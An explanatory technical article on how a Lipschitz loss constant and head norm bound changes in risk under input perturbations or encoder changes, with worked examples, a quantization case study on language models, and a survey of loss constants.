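# Lipschitz losses and robustness to input perturbations: how the loss constant bounds the effect of changes in the representation

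## What are a loss, a representation and a Lipschitz constant?

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns a name for what the picture shows. A change to the pixels that nobody would notice can make even a good classifier return the wrong name, and researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Lipschitz constants offer one way to limit the effect of such changes. A function's Lipschitz constant limits how much its output can change for a given change in its input. The loss, a function that measures how wrong a classifier's answers are, can also have a Lipschitz constant. If it does, a small change inside the classifier can increase the loss only by a limited amount.

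In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered photographs that AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, had labeled correctly. They changed the pixels by about 0.0065 on average, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. AlexNet labeled every altered photograph in their published sample "ostrich". Random noise is far less harmful. When they added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, about half the answers were still correct, while deliberate changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The effect of a change therefore depends heavily on its direction, and a theory of robustness has to deal with the worst direction, which random testing will probably miss.

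Two groups found such inputs independently, both by optimization. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) followed the gradient of a classifier's score until a malicious PDF file was classified as harmless, or a visibly altered handwritten "3" as a "7". Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. A network is a chain of layers, each of which can enlarge a disturbance that reaches it, so Szegedy and colleagues then calculated an upper limit on each layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can enlarge a disturbance.

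### The parts of a classifier

Most modern classifiers have two parts. The encoder g, usually a deep network, turns the input x into a list of numbers g(x), the representation. The head, usually a single matrix W, turns the representation into one score per class:

f(x) = W g(x)

These scores are the logits, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. The split lets a team take an encoder trained by someone else on a huge dataset and train only a new head for its own task. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) study this arrangement in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, and the notation here is theirs.

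For example, suppose a classifier has two classes, "dog" and "ostrich", and its representation is two numbers. The head has the row (2, 1) for "dog" and (1, 2) for "ostrich". A picture of a dog with representation (1, 0) scores 2 for "dog" and 1 for "ostrich". If a small perturbation of the picture moves the representation to (0, 1), the scores swap and the classifier predicts "ostrich". The margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, falls from 1 to −1.

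A loss ℓ(f(x), y) takes the scores f(x) and the correct label y and returns a single number, which is larger for a worse answer. The usual loss for classification is softmax cross-entropy. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. In the example, the probability of "dog" falls from about 0.73 to about 0.27, so the loss rises from 0.31 to 1.31.

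The risk of a classifier is its expected loss over the data distribution, the (usually unknown) source of the inputs and labels:

R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

The adversarial risk lets an opponent perturb every input first, by any δ whose size is at most ε:

R_adv(f) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

The maximum is inside the expectation, so each input gets its own worst perturbation. Adversarial risk is never lower than ordinary risk, because the opponent can always choose δ = 0. A Lipschitz loss helps to bound the gap between the two risks.

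### Norms and dual norms

The symbol ‖δ‖ stands for the size of δ, measured by a norm, which is a rule that assigns a length to a vector. Three norms are common in this field. The 1-norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, the 2-norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the ∞-norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. For example, the vector (3, −4) has a 1-norm of 7, a 2-norm of 5 and an ∞-norm of 4.

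The choice of norm depends on what an attacker can do. Biggio and colleagues limited the number of keywords an attacker could add to a PDF file, which limits the 1-norm of the change, and found that five to ten additions almost always got a file past a linear classifier. For images the ∞-norm is common, so a limit of ε means that no pixel value changes by more than ε.

The three norms hardly differ in two dimensions but can differ widely in many, so a robustness figure is nearly meaningless without its norm. A handwritten digit in the standard MNIST dataset, for example, has 784 pixels. If every pixel changes by 0.1, the ∞-norm of the change is 0.1, the 2-norm is 2.8 and the 1-norm is 78.4. Drusvyatskiy (2020) points out in *Convex Analysis and Nonsmooth Optimization* that any two norms agree up to a constant factor, but this factor can grow with the dimension, so measuring the same quantity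 in two norms can lead to strikingly different conclusions.

Every norm has a partner, its dual norm, which measures how strongly a vector v can act on other vectors. The dual norm of v is the largest value of the product v · u (multiply matching entries, then add) over all vectors u of length at most 1 in the original norm. Take v = (3, −4) again:

| Norm that limits u | Best choice of u | Dual norm of v |
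|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | (0, −1) | 4, the ∞-norm of v |
| 2-norm | (0.6, −0.8) | 5, the 2-norm of v |
| ∞-norm | (1, −1) | 7, the 1-norm of v |

The 1-norm and the ∞-norm are dual to each other, and the 2-norm is its own dual. The definition of the dual norm implies that |v · u| is never more than the dual norm of v times the norm of u. Much of what follows relies on this inequality.

The spectral norm measures the size of a matrix as the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector, with lengths in the 2-norm. The head in the example sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), a stretch of 3, and sends (1, −1) to itself, a stretch of 1. It stretches vectors in every other direction by a factor between 1 and 3, so its spectral norm is 3. The matrix turns a disk of radius 1 into an ellipse whose longest radius is the spectral norm.

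### The Lipschitz constant

A function h is Lipschitz if there is a number L such that, for any two points z and z′ in its domain,

‖h(z) − h(z′)‖ ≤ L ‖z − z′‖

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest L such that ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y. The norms on the outputs and inputs can differ, and *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) defines the constant for any such pair. If f is multiplication by a matrix and both norms are the 2-norm, the constant is the matrix's spectral norm.

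The global constant covers every pair of points in the input space, while a local constant covers only the pairs inside a stated neighborhood. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2020) often takes that neighborhood to be a ball of radius ε around one input. A local constant is never larger than the global one, and it can exist even when a global one doesn't. For example, the function z² has no global constant because it keeps getting steeper, but its constant is 2 between −1 and 1, and 20 between −10 and 10.

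When people speak of a "Lipschitz classifier", they mean that its scores are Lipschitz. The scores change continuously, but the final answer jumps from one class to another at a boundary. A Lipschitz function cannot jump, so the final answer is not Lipschitz unless it is always the same, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

For a function whose output is a single number, calculus supplies the constant. If h is differentiable and its domain is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, then the Lipschitz constant equals the largest dual norm of the gradient ∇h anywhere in the domain (strictly, the supremum). The proof has two halves. For the upper limit, walk in a straight line from z to z′ and add up the slope along the way. When the gradient is continuous, Drusvyatskiy writes this as

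h(z′) − h(z) = ∫₀¹ ∇h(z + t(z′ − z)) · (z′ − z) dt

The dual-norm inequality bounds the integrand by the largest dual norm of the gradient times ‖z′ − z‖, so the difference on the left has the same bound. At a point where the gradient has dual norm G, a tiny step in the direction that attains this norm changes the function by roughly G times the step's length, so no Lipschitz constant can be smaller than G.

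Convexity matters only when deriving a Lipschitz constant from a bound on the gradient. Suppose the domain consists of two separate regions, and a function equals 0 on one and 1 on the other. Its gradient is zero everywhere, but its Lipschitz constant is not, because a straight line between the regions leaves the domain.

The function h(z) = 3z₁ − 4z₂ has gradient (3, −4) at every point. Its Lipschitz constant is 5 when the input is measured in the 2-norm, 7 in the ∞-norm and 4 in the 1-norm. Many functions in machine learning, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have kinks where no gradient exists. Jordan and Dimakis proved a version of the result that covers these functions and functions with several outputs. It uses the gradients (or, for several outputs, the matrices of partial derivatives) at nearby points where these exist.

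Lipschitz constants also multiply along a chain. Suppose h has constant A and k has constant B. Then

‖k(h(z)) − k(h(z′))‖ ≤ B ‖h(z) − h(z′)‖ ≤ B A ‖z − z′‖

so applying h and then k gives a function with a constant of at most AB. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove this for one norm throughout. With mixed norms it still holds, provided that the norm on the output of h is also the norm on the input of k.

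The product is only an upper limit on the true constant, and it can be a loose one. Suppose one matrix doubles the first coordinate, another halves it, and both leave the second alone. Their spectral norms are 2 and 1, with a product of 2, but applying both matrices changes nothing, so the true constant is 1. This slack builds up in a deep network. Szegedy and colleagues computed upper limits between 2.75 and 11 for the eight weight layers of AlexNet, which multiply to about 790,000. They noted that large limits do not prove that adversarial examples exist, though small enough ones would rule them out.

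### From the input to the loss

A loss has two arguments, the scores and the label, and the Lipschitz condition concerns only the first. A loss is Lipschitz in its first argument, with loss constant C, if

|ℓ(r, y) − ℓ(r′, y)| ≤ C ‖r − r′‖

for every label y and any two score vectors r and r′. The same y appears in both terms on the left. This fits the problem, since a dog remains a dog after a few pixels change. It is also unavoidable for a loss like cross-entropy. Keep the scores in the example at 2 and 1 and switch the label from "dog" to "ostrich", and the loss jumps from 0.31 to 1.31 while the scores have moved a distance of zero. No multiple of zero covers that jump. Nern and colleagues ask for the inequality only on scores that the model can actually produce, which is a milder demand than asking for it everywhere.

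The effect of a perturbation then passes through four stages:

input change → representation change → score change → loss change

The encoder determines how much a change in the input moves the representation, the head determines how much that moves the scores, and the loss function determines how much that changes the loss. The encoder is the hardest to bound because it is deep, and the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants can reach the hundreds of thousands. Nern and colleagues leave the encoder's constant out of their bound and instead measure how far perturbations move the representation. The remaining constants are manageable. The size of the head limits the change in the scores, and the loss's Lipschitz constant, C, limits the change in the loss.

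In the example, the representation moved from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of about 1.41 in the 2-norm. The head has a spectral norm of 3, so a move of that length could have changed the scores by as much as 4.24. The scores actually changed by 1.41, and the loss rose by 1. A move in the direction (1, 1), which this head stretches most, would have raised both scores equally and left the loss unchanged.

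## How does a small change in the representation become a bounded change in risk?

Suppose an input x changes to x′ while its correct label y stays the same. The representation moves from g(x) to g(x′), and the scores move from f(x) to f(x′). The loss constant C limits how much the loss can change:

|ℓ(f(x′), y) − ℓ(f(x), y)| ≤ C ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖

Because the head is linear, the change in the scores depends only on the change in the representation. (Many heads also add a constant to each score, but it cancels in the subtraction.)

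f(x′) − f(x) = W (g(x′) − g(x))

Let L(W) be a limit on the factor by which the head can stretch a vector, so that

‖W (g(x′) − g(x))‖ ≤ L(W) ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂

Substituting these into the first line gives the central inequality:

|ℓ(f(x′), y) − ℓ(f(x), y)| ≤ C · L(W) · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂

The 2-norm measures the change in the representation, but another norm can measure the change in the scores, as long as C and L(W) both use it. Nern and colleagues give L(W) for three norms, and their values come from bounding the change in each class's score. If u is the change in the representation and Wᵢ is the head's row for class i, the score of class i changes by Wᵢ · u, which is at most ‖Wᵢ‖₂ ‖u‖₂ by the dual-norm inequality.

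- For the ∞-norm, L(W) is the length of the longest row, because no single score can change by more than this length times ‖u‖₂.
- For the 1-norm, which adds up the changes in all the scores, L(W) is the sum of the row lengths.
- For the 2-norm, L(W) is the spectral norm, by definition.

The sum of row lengths is usually an overestimate, since one vector u can rarely line up with every row at once. The other two values are exact. Nern and colleagues make a small error in their proof for the 2-norm. They add up the squares of the row limits, which gives the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries). The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm and often larger. Their stated result is still correct, because it follows directly from the definition of the spectral norm.

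### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has three classes and represents each input as two numbers. The weight matrix of its linear head has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and class 1 is correct. A perturbation moves the representation from (2, 0.5) to (1.8, 0.8), a distance of 0.361. The scores change from (2, 0.5, −2) to (1.8, 0.8, −1.8), and the cross-entropy rises by 0.117, from 0.216 to 0.333.

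For the bound, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, give cross-entropy a loss constant of at most √2 in the 2-norm and 2 in the ∞-norm. In the 1-norm the constant is 1, since no entry of the gradient is larger than 1. The spectral norm of this head is √2, so the 2-norm version of the bound is √2 × √2 × 0.361, or about 0.72. Anyone who knows the actual change in the scores can skip the head and multiply that change by C, which gives a smaller number:

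| Norm on the scores | C | L(W) | Bound from the representation change | Bound from the actual score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-norm | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| ∞-norm | 2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 1-norm | 1 | 3 | 1.08 | 0.70 |

All six numbers are valid bounds on the true change of 0.117. In the fourth column, the 2-norm and the ∞-norm happen to agree for this head.

### When is the bound tight?

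The 2-norm bound is about 6.2 times the true change, partly because of the head. This head stretches vectors most along the first coordinate, by a factor of 1.41, but the perturbation was mostly along the second, and the head stretched it by a factor of only 1.14. This difference accounts for a factor of 1.24 in the 6.2.

Another part comes from the direction the scores moved. The loss rises fastest along its gradient, but the scores moved at an angle of about 29 degrees to it, which reduces the rise by a further factor of 1.14.

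The remaining factor of about 4.4 comes from the steepness of the loss. The gradient of cross-entropy has a length close to √2 only where the classifier is nearly certain of a single wrong class. In the example, the probability of the correct class fell from 0.81 to 0.72, and over that range the gradient's length was between 0.27 and 0.39.

The bound holds with equality only if the representation moves in the direction that the head stretches most, the resulting change in the scores points along the gradient of the loss, and both happen where the loss is steepest. The same head comes very close to this when class 1 is correct and the representation moves from (−5, 0) to (−6, 0). The classifier is already almost certain of class 3, and the loss rises from 10.007 to 12.002, a change of 1.996 against a bound of 2. No smaller constant would therefore be valid for this head at every possible score.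 But the bound is nearly tight only for inputs that the classifier already gets badly wrong, and people mostly want to protect inputs that it gets right.

### From one input to the risk

Because the central inequality holds for every input, it also holds on average. If a fixed rule, such as a slight blur, changes every input, the risk changes by at most C · L(W) times the average distance the representations move.

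For adversarial risk, the inequality holds for every permitted δ, including the one that raises the loss most, so

R_adv(f) − R(f) ≤ C · L(W) · E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ]

The expectation on the right is the representation sensitivity. The perturbation that moves the representation furthest is often not the one that increases the loss most, which makes the bound looser still. But the representation sensitivity doesn't depend on labels or a head, so we can compute it from unlabeled images before choosing a task.

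Nern and colleagues state this result in two forms. Their Lemma 1 is about a particular dataset. If the loss has constant C in the 1-norm, 2-norm or ∞-norm on the scores that the model can produce, then for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ,

(1/n) Σ [ max ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) − ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) ] ≤ C · L(W) · (1/n) Σ max ‖g(xᵢ + δ) − g(xᵢ)‖₂

where both maxima run over the permitted perturbations. There is no probability in this statement. It is the central inequality, averaged over n inputs.

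Their Theorem 1 is about the whole data distribution, of which the dataset is only a sample. It needs two more assumptions, that the inputs are independent draws from the distribution and that the loss always lies between 0 and some number M. Then, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

R_adv(f) − R(f) ≤ C · L(W) · (1/n) Σ max ‖g(xᵢ + δ) − g(xᵢ)‖₂ + M √( ln(2/ρ) / (2n) )

The proof adds one step to the lemma. Let Dᵢ be the largest increase in loss that a perturbation can cause on input i. Because the Dᵢ are independent and each lies between 0 and M, Hoeffding's inequality implies that their sample average differs from their expectation by s or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2ns²/M²). Setting this probability equal to ρ and solving for s gives the last term of the theorem. The expectation of Dᵢ is R_adv(f) − R(f), and Lemma 1 bounds the sample average, which completes the proof.

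With 10,000 inputs and ρ = 0.05, the sampling term is 0.0136 M, where M is the upper limit on the loss. Cross-entropy has no upper limit in general, but it has one if no representation is longer than some length G. A representation of all zeros gives equal scores and a loss of ln K, where K is the number of classes, so by the central inequality no loss can exceed ln K + C · L(W) · G. With 10 classes, C · L(W) = 2 and G = 10, M is about 22.3 and the sampling term is about 0.30, which is not negligible. Halving it takes four times as many inputs.

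The theorem requires inputs that were not used to train the encoder or the head, because Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the model does not depend on the sample. It also requires the true maximum over δ. In practice, people search for that maximum with an attack, which may not find it. If the resulting sensitivity is too low, the right-hand side is only an estimate, not a guarantee.

### Why a bound on the loss is not a bound on accuracy

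The bound is additive, so it allows a larger relative increase when the clean risk is small. In the three-class example, the loss starts at 0.216 and the bound is 0.72, which allows a loss of up to about 0.94, more than four times the original. A classifier with the same head and the same change in representation has the same bound of 0.72 even if its loss starts at 0.01, so its loss could rise to as much as 0.73, which is 73 times the original.

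The bound is also on the loss, and a change in loss is a poor guide to whether the prediction changed. In the example, the loss rose by half, yet class 1 still had the highest score. Moving the representation from (0.51, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.51) raises the loss by only 0.012, within the bound of 0.028, but switches the prediction from class 1 to class 2. Accuracy depends on the predicted class, which is not a Lipschitz function of the representation even when the scores are.

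*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) objects that limiting the change in a Lipschitz loss, as Cisse and colleagues aimed to do, does not by itself make a network robust. Dividing every score by 100 reduces both the network's Lipschitz constant and the bound on the change in loss by a factor of 100, but every prediction stays the same and every adversarial example still works.

The adversarial risk R_adv(f) indirectly limits the error rate under attack. When a classifier gives a wrong answer, some other class scores at least as high as the correct one, so the correct class has a probability of at most one half and the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or 0.693. The share of inputs that an attacker can make the classifier get wrong is therefore at most R_adv(f)/0.693. Because R_adv(f) includes the clean risk as well as the increase under attack, dividing the scores by 100 does not make this bound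 misleadingly small. With three classes and scores near zero, every input has a loss of about 1.10, so the bound on the error rate is about 160%, which is uninformative. Guarantees about the predictions themselves come from margins, which need a separate argument.

### Nonlinear heads and encoders with a known constant

Nern and colleagues note that their theorems do not cover nonlinear heads, but the proof extends to any head h with Lipschitz constant L(h) on the representations that can occur. L(h) replaces L(W), and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

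Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, use a head of this kind to study how well a trained network does on unseen data. They split the network at any layer, with the encoder before the split and the head after it. They then multiply a bound on the gradient of the loss by the largest spectral norm of the head's matrix of partial derivatives. Like any bound on derivatives, this product gives a Lipschitz constant only where the domain is convex.

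We can also choose where to make the cut when bounding the effect of a perturbation. Every cut gives a valid bound, but a later cut can give a tighter one because fewer layers contribute a worst-case factor. In the three-class example, the bound was 0.58 when we measured the change at the scores and 0.72 when we measured it at the representation. However, the scores exist only after someone has trained a head for a particular task, while the representation is available beforehand.

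It is also possible to go the other way and bound the encoder too. If the encoder has a known Lipschitz constant L(g), then no perturbation of size ε can move the representation by more than L(g) · ε, and

R_adv(f) − R(f) ≤ C · L(W) · L(g) · ε

Cisse and colleagues published this bound in 2017, with a single constant for the whole network instead of L(W) · L(g). *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing* (Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti, 2020) gives a version for very small perturbations. In this version, the largest gradient of the loss with respect to the input is at most the loss constant times the predictor's constant.

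This bound is a guarantee because computing it doesn't require a search for the worst perturbation. However, it is never tighter than the bound that uses the true representation sensitivity, and for an ordinary deep network it is far too loose to be useful. The limits that Szegedy and colleagues computed for AlexNet multiply to about 790,000. With C = √2, the bound on the increase in loss from a perturbation with a 2-norm of 0.01 would be about 11,000.

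Local Lipschitz constants help somewhat. Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, study linear heads on learned representations. They use the fact that many ReLU neurons output zero throughout a small neighborhood of an input, so their rows and columns can be deleted before computing the spectral norms for that neighborhood. In typical settings this made the constant two to three times smaller than the global one, which is a small gain compared with a factor of 790,000.

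A similar argument works for decisions instead of losses. Suppose a classifier's answer stays the same within a distance r of a representation. Khalid and Paaßen (2026) prove in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training* that the answer then stays the same within r/L(g) of the input, where L(g) is the encoder's Lipschitz constant, because a smaller input change cannot move the representation by more than r. They call the theorem "somewhat trivial", which is fair, but L(g) is hard to know. Their training method penalizes the encoder when it moves a training image and a randomly perturbed copy too far apart. This encourages a small L(g) but does not prove a bound on it, because the method checks only the sampled copies.

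### Replacing the encoder while keeping the head

Nothing in the central inequality requires the representation to change because of a perturbed input. The input can stay the same while the encoder changes, for instance when a company compresses a model or updates it. If ĝ is the new encoder and the head stays fixed, then

|R(Wĝ) − R(Wg)| ≤ C · L(W) · E‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖₂

There is no maximum to search for, so anyone who can run both encoders can estimate the right-hand side by averaging.

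*PRISM* (Lin and Sun, 2026) applies this idea to language models. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), so each token in its vocabulary is a class with its own row in the head. Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 such rows. The spectral norm of the head tends to grow with the number of rows, and √2 times this model's norm is 133.8.

Lin and Sun found a much smaller constant by treating the head and the cross-entropy as one function. If pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to class j, the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation is

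Σ over j ≠ y of pⱼ (Wⱼ − W_y)

The probabilities in this sum add up to at most 1, so the gradient is never longer than the largest distance between two rows of the head. That distance is 2.61 for Llama-3.1-8B, about 51 times smaller than 133.8, and for Qwen3-8B-Base the reduction is 64-fold. This bound is smaller because cross-entropy depends only on differences between scores. Adding the same vector to every row can make the spectral norm huge, but it changes neither the probabilities nor the distances between rows.

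This constant can replace C · L(W) in any of the bounds above if the loss is cross-entropy and the head is linear. It is at most twice the length of the longest row, which is the constant in the ∞-norm version by Nern and colleagues. Their version therefore already avoids most of the trouble with large vocabularies. In the three-class example, the rows farthest apart are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), at a distance of 2, so the new constant does not improve on theirs.

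If the head also changes, from W to Ŵ, we can compare both models with a hybrid that has the new encoder and the old head. The change of head adds at most C · E‖(W − Ŵ)ĝ(x)‖₂ to the bound. Lin and Sun use root-mean-square distances instead of averages, which makes both terms slightly larger but easier to break into parts.

They tested the bound on models after quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. All 360 of their measurements satisfied it, but it was extremely loose. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

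| Approximate bits per weight | Bound on the change in risk | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 23.0 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 98.1 | 0.0356 |
| 3 | 143.8 | 0.0808 |
| 2 | 267.7 | 0.3658 |

The bound is about 730 times the measured change at two bits and roughly 100,000 times at eight bits. Lin and Sun give two reasons for the gap. First, the constant reflects the steepest part of the loss, but the real gradient is nearly zero on tokens that the model predicts correctly and confidently. Second, the bound adds up the sizes of the changes on individual tokens, while in the actual risk, increases and decreases in loss partly cancel. Cancellation matters most when the changes are small, which fits the pattern in the table.

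The bound still ranked the compressed models in nearly the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.875 across two models and five benchmarks (1 would be a perfect match). Lin and Sun recommend using it for ranking. The same run of the model that gives the bound also gives the measured change in risk, so using the bound to predict damage saves no work on a large test set. On a very small test set, the bound may rank models more accurately than the measured change does. In a separate test with eight text sequences, the ranking from a version of the bound had a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking found on 512 sequences, compared with about 0.80 for the measured change on the same eight.

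When the two encoders produce representations of different lengths, one cannot be subtracted from the other. One remedy is "stitching", which puts a linear map S between the new encoder and the old head, so that Sĝ(x) replaces ĝ(x). *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the resulting error using the head's Lipschitz constant and the error left after fitting one representation to the other by linear regression.

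### Refitting the head

After an encoder changes, a team will often train a new head for it. The relevant comparison is then between the best that each encoder can do. Let R*(g) be the lowest risk that any head with L(W) ≤ B can reach on the representation g. Then

|R*(ĝ) − R*(g)| ≤ C · B · E‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖₂

To prove this, we attach the best head for g to ĝ without retraining it. By the fixed-head bound, its risk rises by at most C · B · E‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖₂. The best head for ĝ does at least as well as this one, so R*(ĝ) exceeds R*(g) by no more than that amount. Swapping the two encoders gives the other direction. (If no head attains the lowest risk, one that comes arbitrarily close will do.) The argument also holds for nonlinear heads, as long as each has a Lipschitz constant of at most B.

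The limit B has to be the same for both encoders. Dividing every representation by 10 loses no information, but a head then needs weights 10 times as large to produce the same scores, and those weights may exceed B.

The result concerns the best permitted head, which training may not find. Kumar and Kargaran (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Risk Certificates for Representation-Based Prediction*, study the lowest risk among permitted heads for predicting a number under squared loss. On a bicycle rental dataset, they examined 54 combinations of a prediction target and a representation, each with an error threshold. Every combination had a permitted head that met the threshold, but in 39 of them both heads they fitted missed it.

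The refitted-head bound can be extremely pessimistic. Suppose the new encoder rotates every representation by 180 degrees, so that ĝ(x) = −g(x). A new head with all its signs reversed produces the same scores as before and has the same norm, so the best risk does not change. But in the three-class example the representation moves from (2, 0.5) to (−2, −0.5), a distance of 4.12, and with C · B = 2 the bound for that input is 8.2. The distance is a better guide when the head is fixed, since the old head's loss on this input would rise from 0.216 to 4.10.

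Any other rotation or reflection behaves in the same way, because a head can undo it without changing its spectral norm or the lengths of its rows. We can therefore tighten the bound for refitted heads by rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible before measuring the distance. The bound still holds with this smaller distance, which is a form of the Procrustes distance.

In *GULP*, Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) go further and compare the predictions of refitted heads directly. They center and rescale both representations, then fit a linear head to each by least squares with a penalty on large weights. Their distance is the largest root-mean-square difference between the two heads' predictions over all targets of limited size. They prove that it is zero exactly when one representation is a rotation or reflection of the other. It therefore ignores differences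 that a new head can undo without increasing the weight penalty, which the raw distance counts in full.

Even after the best rotation, a large distance between representations is weak evidence of harm. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) compared the Procrustes distance with the average difference between the best linear predictions from two suitably normalized representations in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. The predictions must be similar if the Procrustes distance is small, but they can also be similar when it is large. This mismatch between the two measures can grow when the representations differ along many dimensions at once.

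## Which losses are Lipschitz, and with what constants?

Every bound so far contains the loss constant C, the steepest slope the loss can have as the scores change with the label fixed. If the loss depends on a single score s, we can find C by differentiating the loss with respect to s and taking the largest absolute slope. At a kink, we only need to check the slopes on either side.

| Loss | Definition | Slope | Constant |
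|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge (y = ±1) | max(0, 1 − ys) | 0 or −y | 1 |
| Logistic (y = ±1) | ln(1 + e^(−ys)) | between 0 and −y | 1 |
| Absolute | s − y without its sign | −1 or 1 | 1 |
| Huber | (s − y)²/2 up to an error of κ, then a straight line | s − y, capped at ±κ | κ |
| Quantile | a(y − s) if s is too low, (1 − a)(s − y) if it is too high | −a or 1 − a | the larger of a and 1 − a |

The user chooses κ and a. With a = 0.9, for example, the quantile loss penalizes a forecast nine times as heavily for being too low as for being too high, and its constant is 0.9. The slope of the logistic loss approaches 1 as the prediction gets worse but never reaches it. Its constant is still 1, because no smaller number works for every pair of scores. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) derives the constants for the hinge and logistic losses in the same way. Nern and colleagues list the logistic,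 hinge, Huber and quantile losses as suitable for their theorem but don't give the constants.

When a loss depends on K scores at once, the constant also depends on the norm that measures the change in the scores:

| Loss | 1-norm | 2-norm | ∞-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 1 | √2 | 2 |
| Ramp loss of slope 1/γ | 1/γ | √2/γ | 2/γ |
| Unsquared Euclidean error, ‖s − y‖₂ | 1 | 1 | √K |
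| Absolute error, added up over K outputs | 1 | √K | K |

The Euclidean error is the distance from the prediction to the target. By the triangle inequality, moving the prediction by some distance changes the error by at most that distance, so the Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm is 1.

### Softmax cross-entropy

The cross-entropy of a score vector s with correct class y is

ℓ(s, y) = −s_y + ln Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

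The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score of a wrong class j is pⱼ, the probability that softmax gives to that class. For the correct class y, the derivative is p_y − 1. The gradient is therefore p − e_y, where e_y is the one-hot label, a vector with a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere.

The loss constant is the largest dual norm of this gradient. The three norms in the table belong to a family in which the norm with exponent m adds up the m-th powers of the entries' sizes and takes the m-th root. (The ∞-norm is the limit as m grows.) The dual norm has the exponent q for which 1/m + 1/q = 1. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks*, bound the gradient for the whole family at once. Their main step is

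(1 − p_y)^q + Σ over j ≠ y of pⱼ^q ≤ 2 (1 − p_y)^q

The left-hand side is the q-th power of the gradient's dual norm. The inequality holds because the wrong classes' probabilities add up to 1 − p_y, and a sum of q-th powers of positive numbers is never more than the q-th power of their sum. Taking the q-th root gives

‖p − e_y‖_q ≤ 2^(1/q) (1 − p_y)

Since 1 − p_y is less than 1, the loss constant is at most 2^(1/q). No smaller constant works, because the gradient's dual norm approaches 2^(1/q) as the probability of one wrong class approaches 1. If we measure the scores in the 1-norm, q is infinite and the constant is 1. For the 2-norm, q is 2 and the constant is √2, and for the ∞-norm, q is 1 and the constant is 2.

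The same gradient also limits the size of a trained head. The gradient of the loss with respect to the head's weights is p − e_y multiplied by the representation, so its size is at most √2 times the representation's length. Suppose training adds a penalty of λ/2 times the squared Frobenius norm of W. At the minimum, the penalty's gradient λW balances the average gradient of the loss. *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) concludes that the Frobenius norm of W is at most √2 B/λ, where B is the length of the longest representation (after appending a 1 to each so that W can include the constants added to the scores). The spectral norm is no larger, so C · L(W) is at most 2B/λ for any dataset. This limit is very weak in practice (2,000 when B = 10 and λ = 0.01), so it is much better to train the head and measure it.

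### Why papers quote different constants

Published Lipschitz constants for cross-entropy include 1, √2 and 2, and they often differ only because the scores are measured in different norms. Nern and colleagues use 2 because they measure the scores in the ∞-norm. One step in their proof bounds the change in loss in only one direction, but swapping the two score vectors gives the other direction, so the result is correct.

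Some published values are just loose. In *A Generalization Bound for a Family of Implicit Networks*, Wu Fung and Berkels (2024) also give a constant of 2, but in the 2-norm. They find the right gradient, p − e_y, and then bound its length by the sum of the lengths of p and e_y, each of which is at most 1. That bound would be tight only if the two vectors could point in opposite directions, and they can't because neither has a negative entry. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* gets √2 from the fact that p and e_y are both probability vectors, and no two probability vectors are more than √2 apart. The main term in Wu Fung and Berkels's generalization bound is proportional to the loss constant, so using 2 instead of √2 makes that term about 41% larger than necessary.

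The Lipschitz constant also depends on the number of scores. A two-class classifier can produce a single score s, or two scores whose difference is s. The loss is the same function of s either way, but its constant is 1 for the single score and √2 for the pair in the 2-norm. The pair's constant is larger because raising one score by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 changes s by 1 but moves the pair a distance of only about 0.71.

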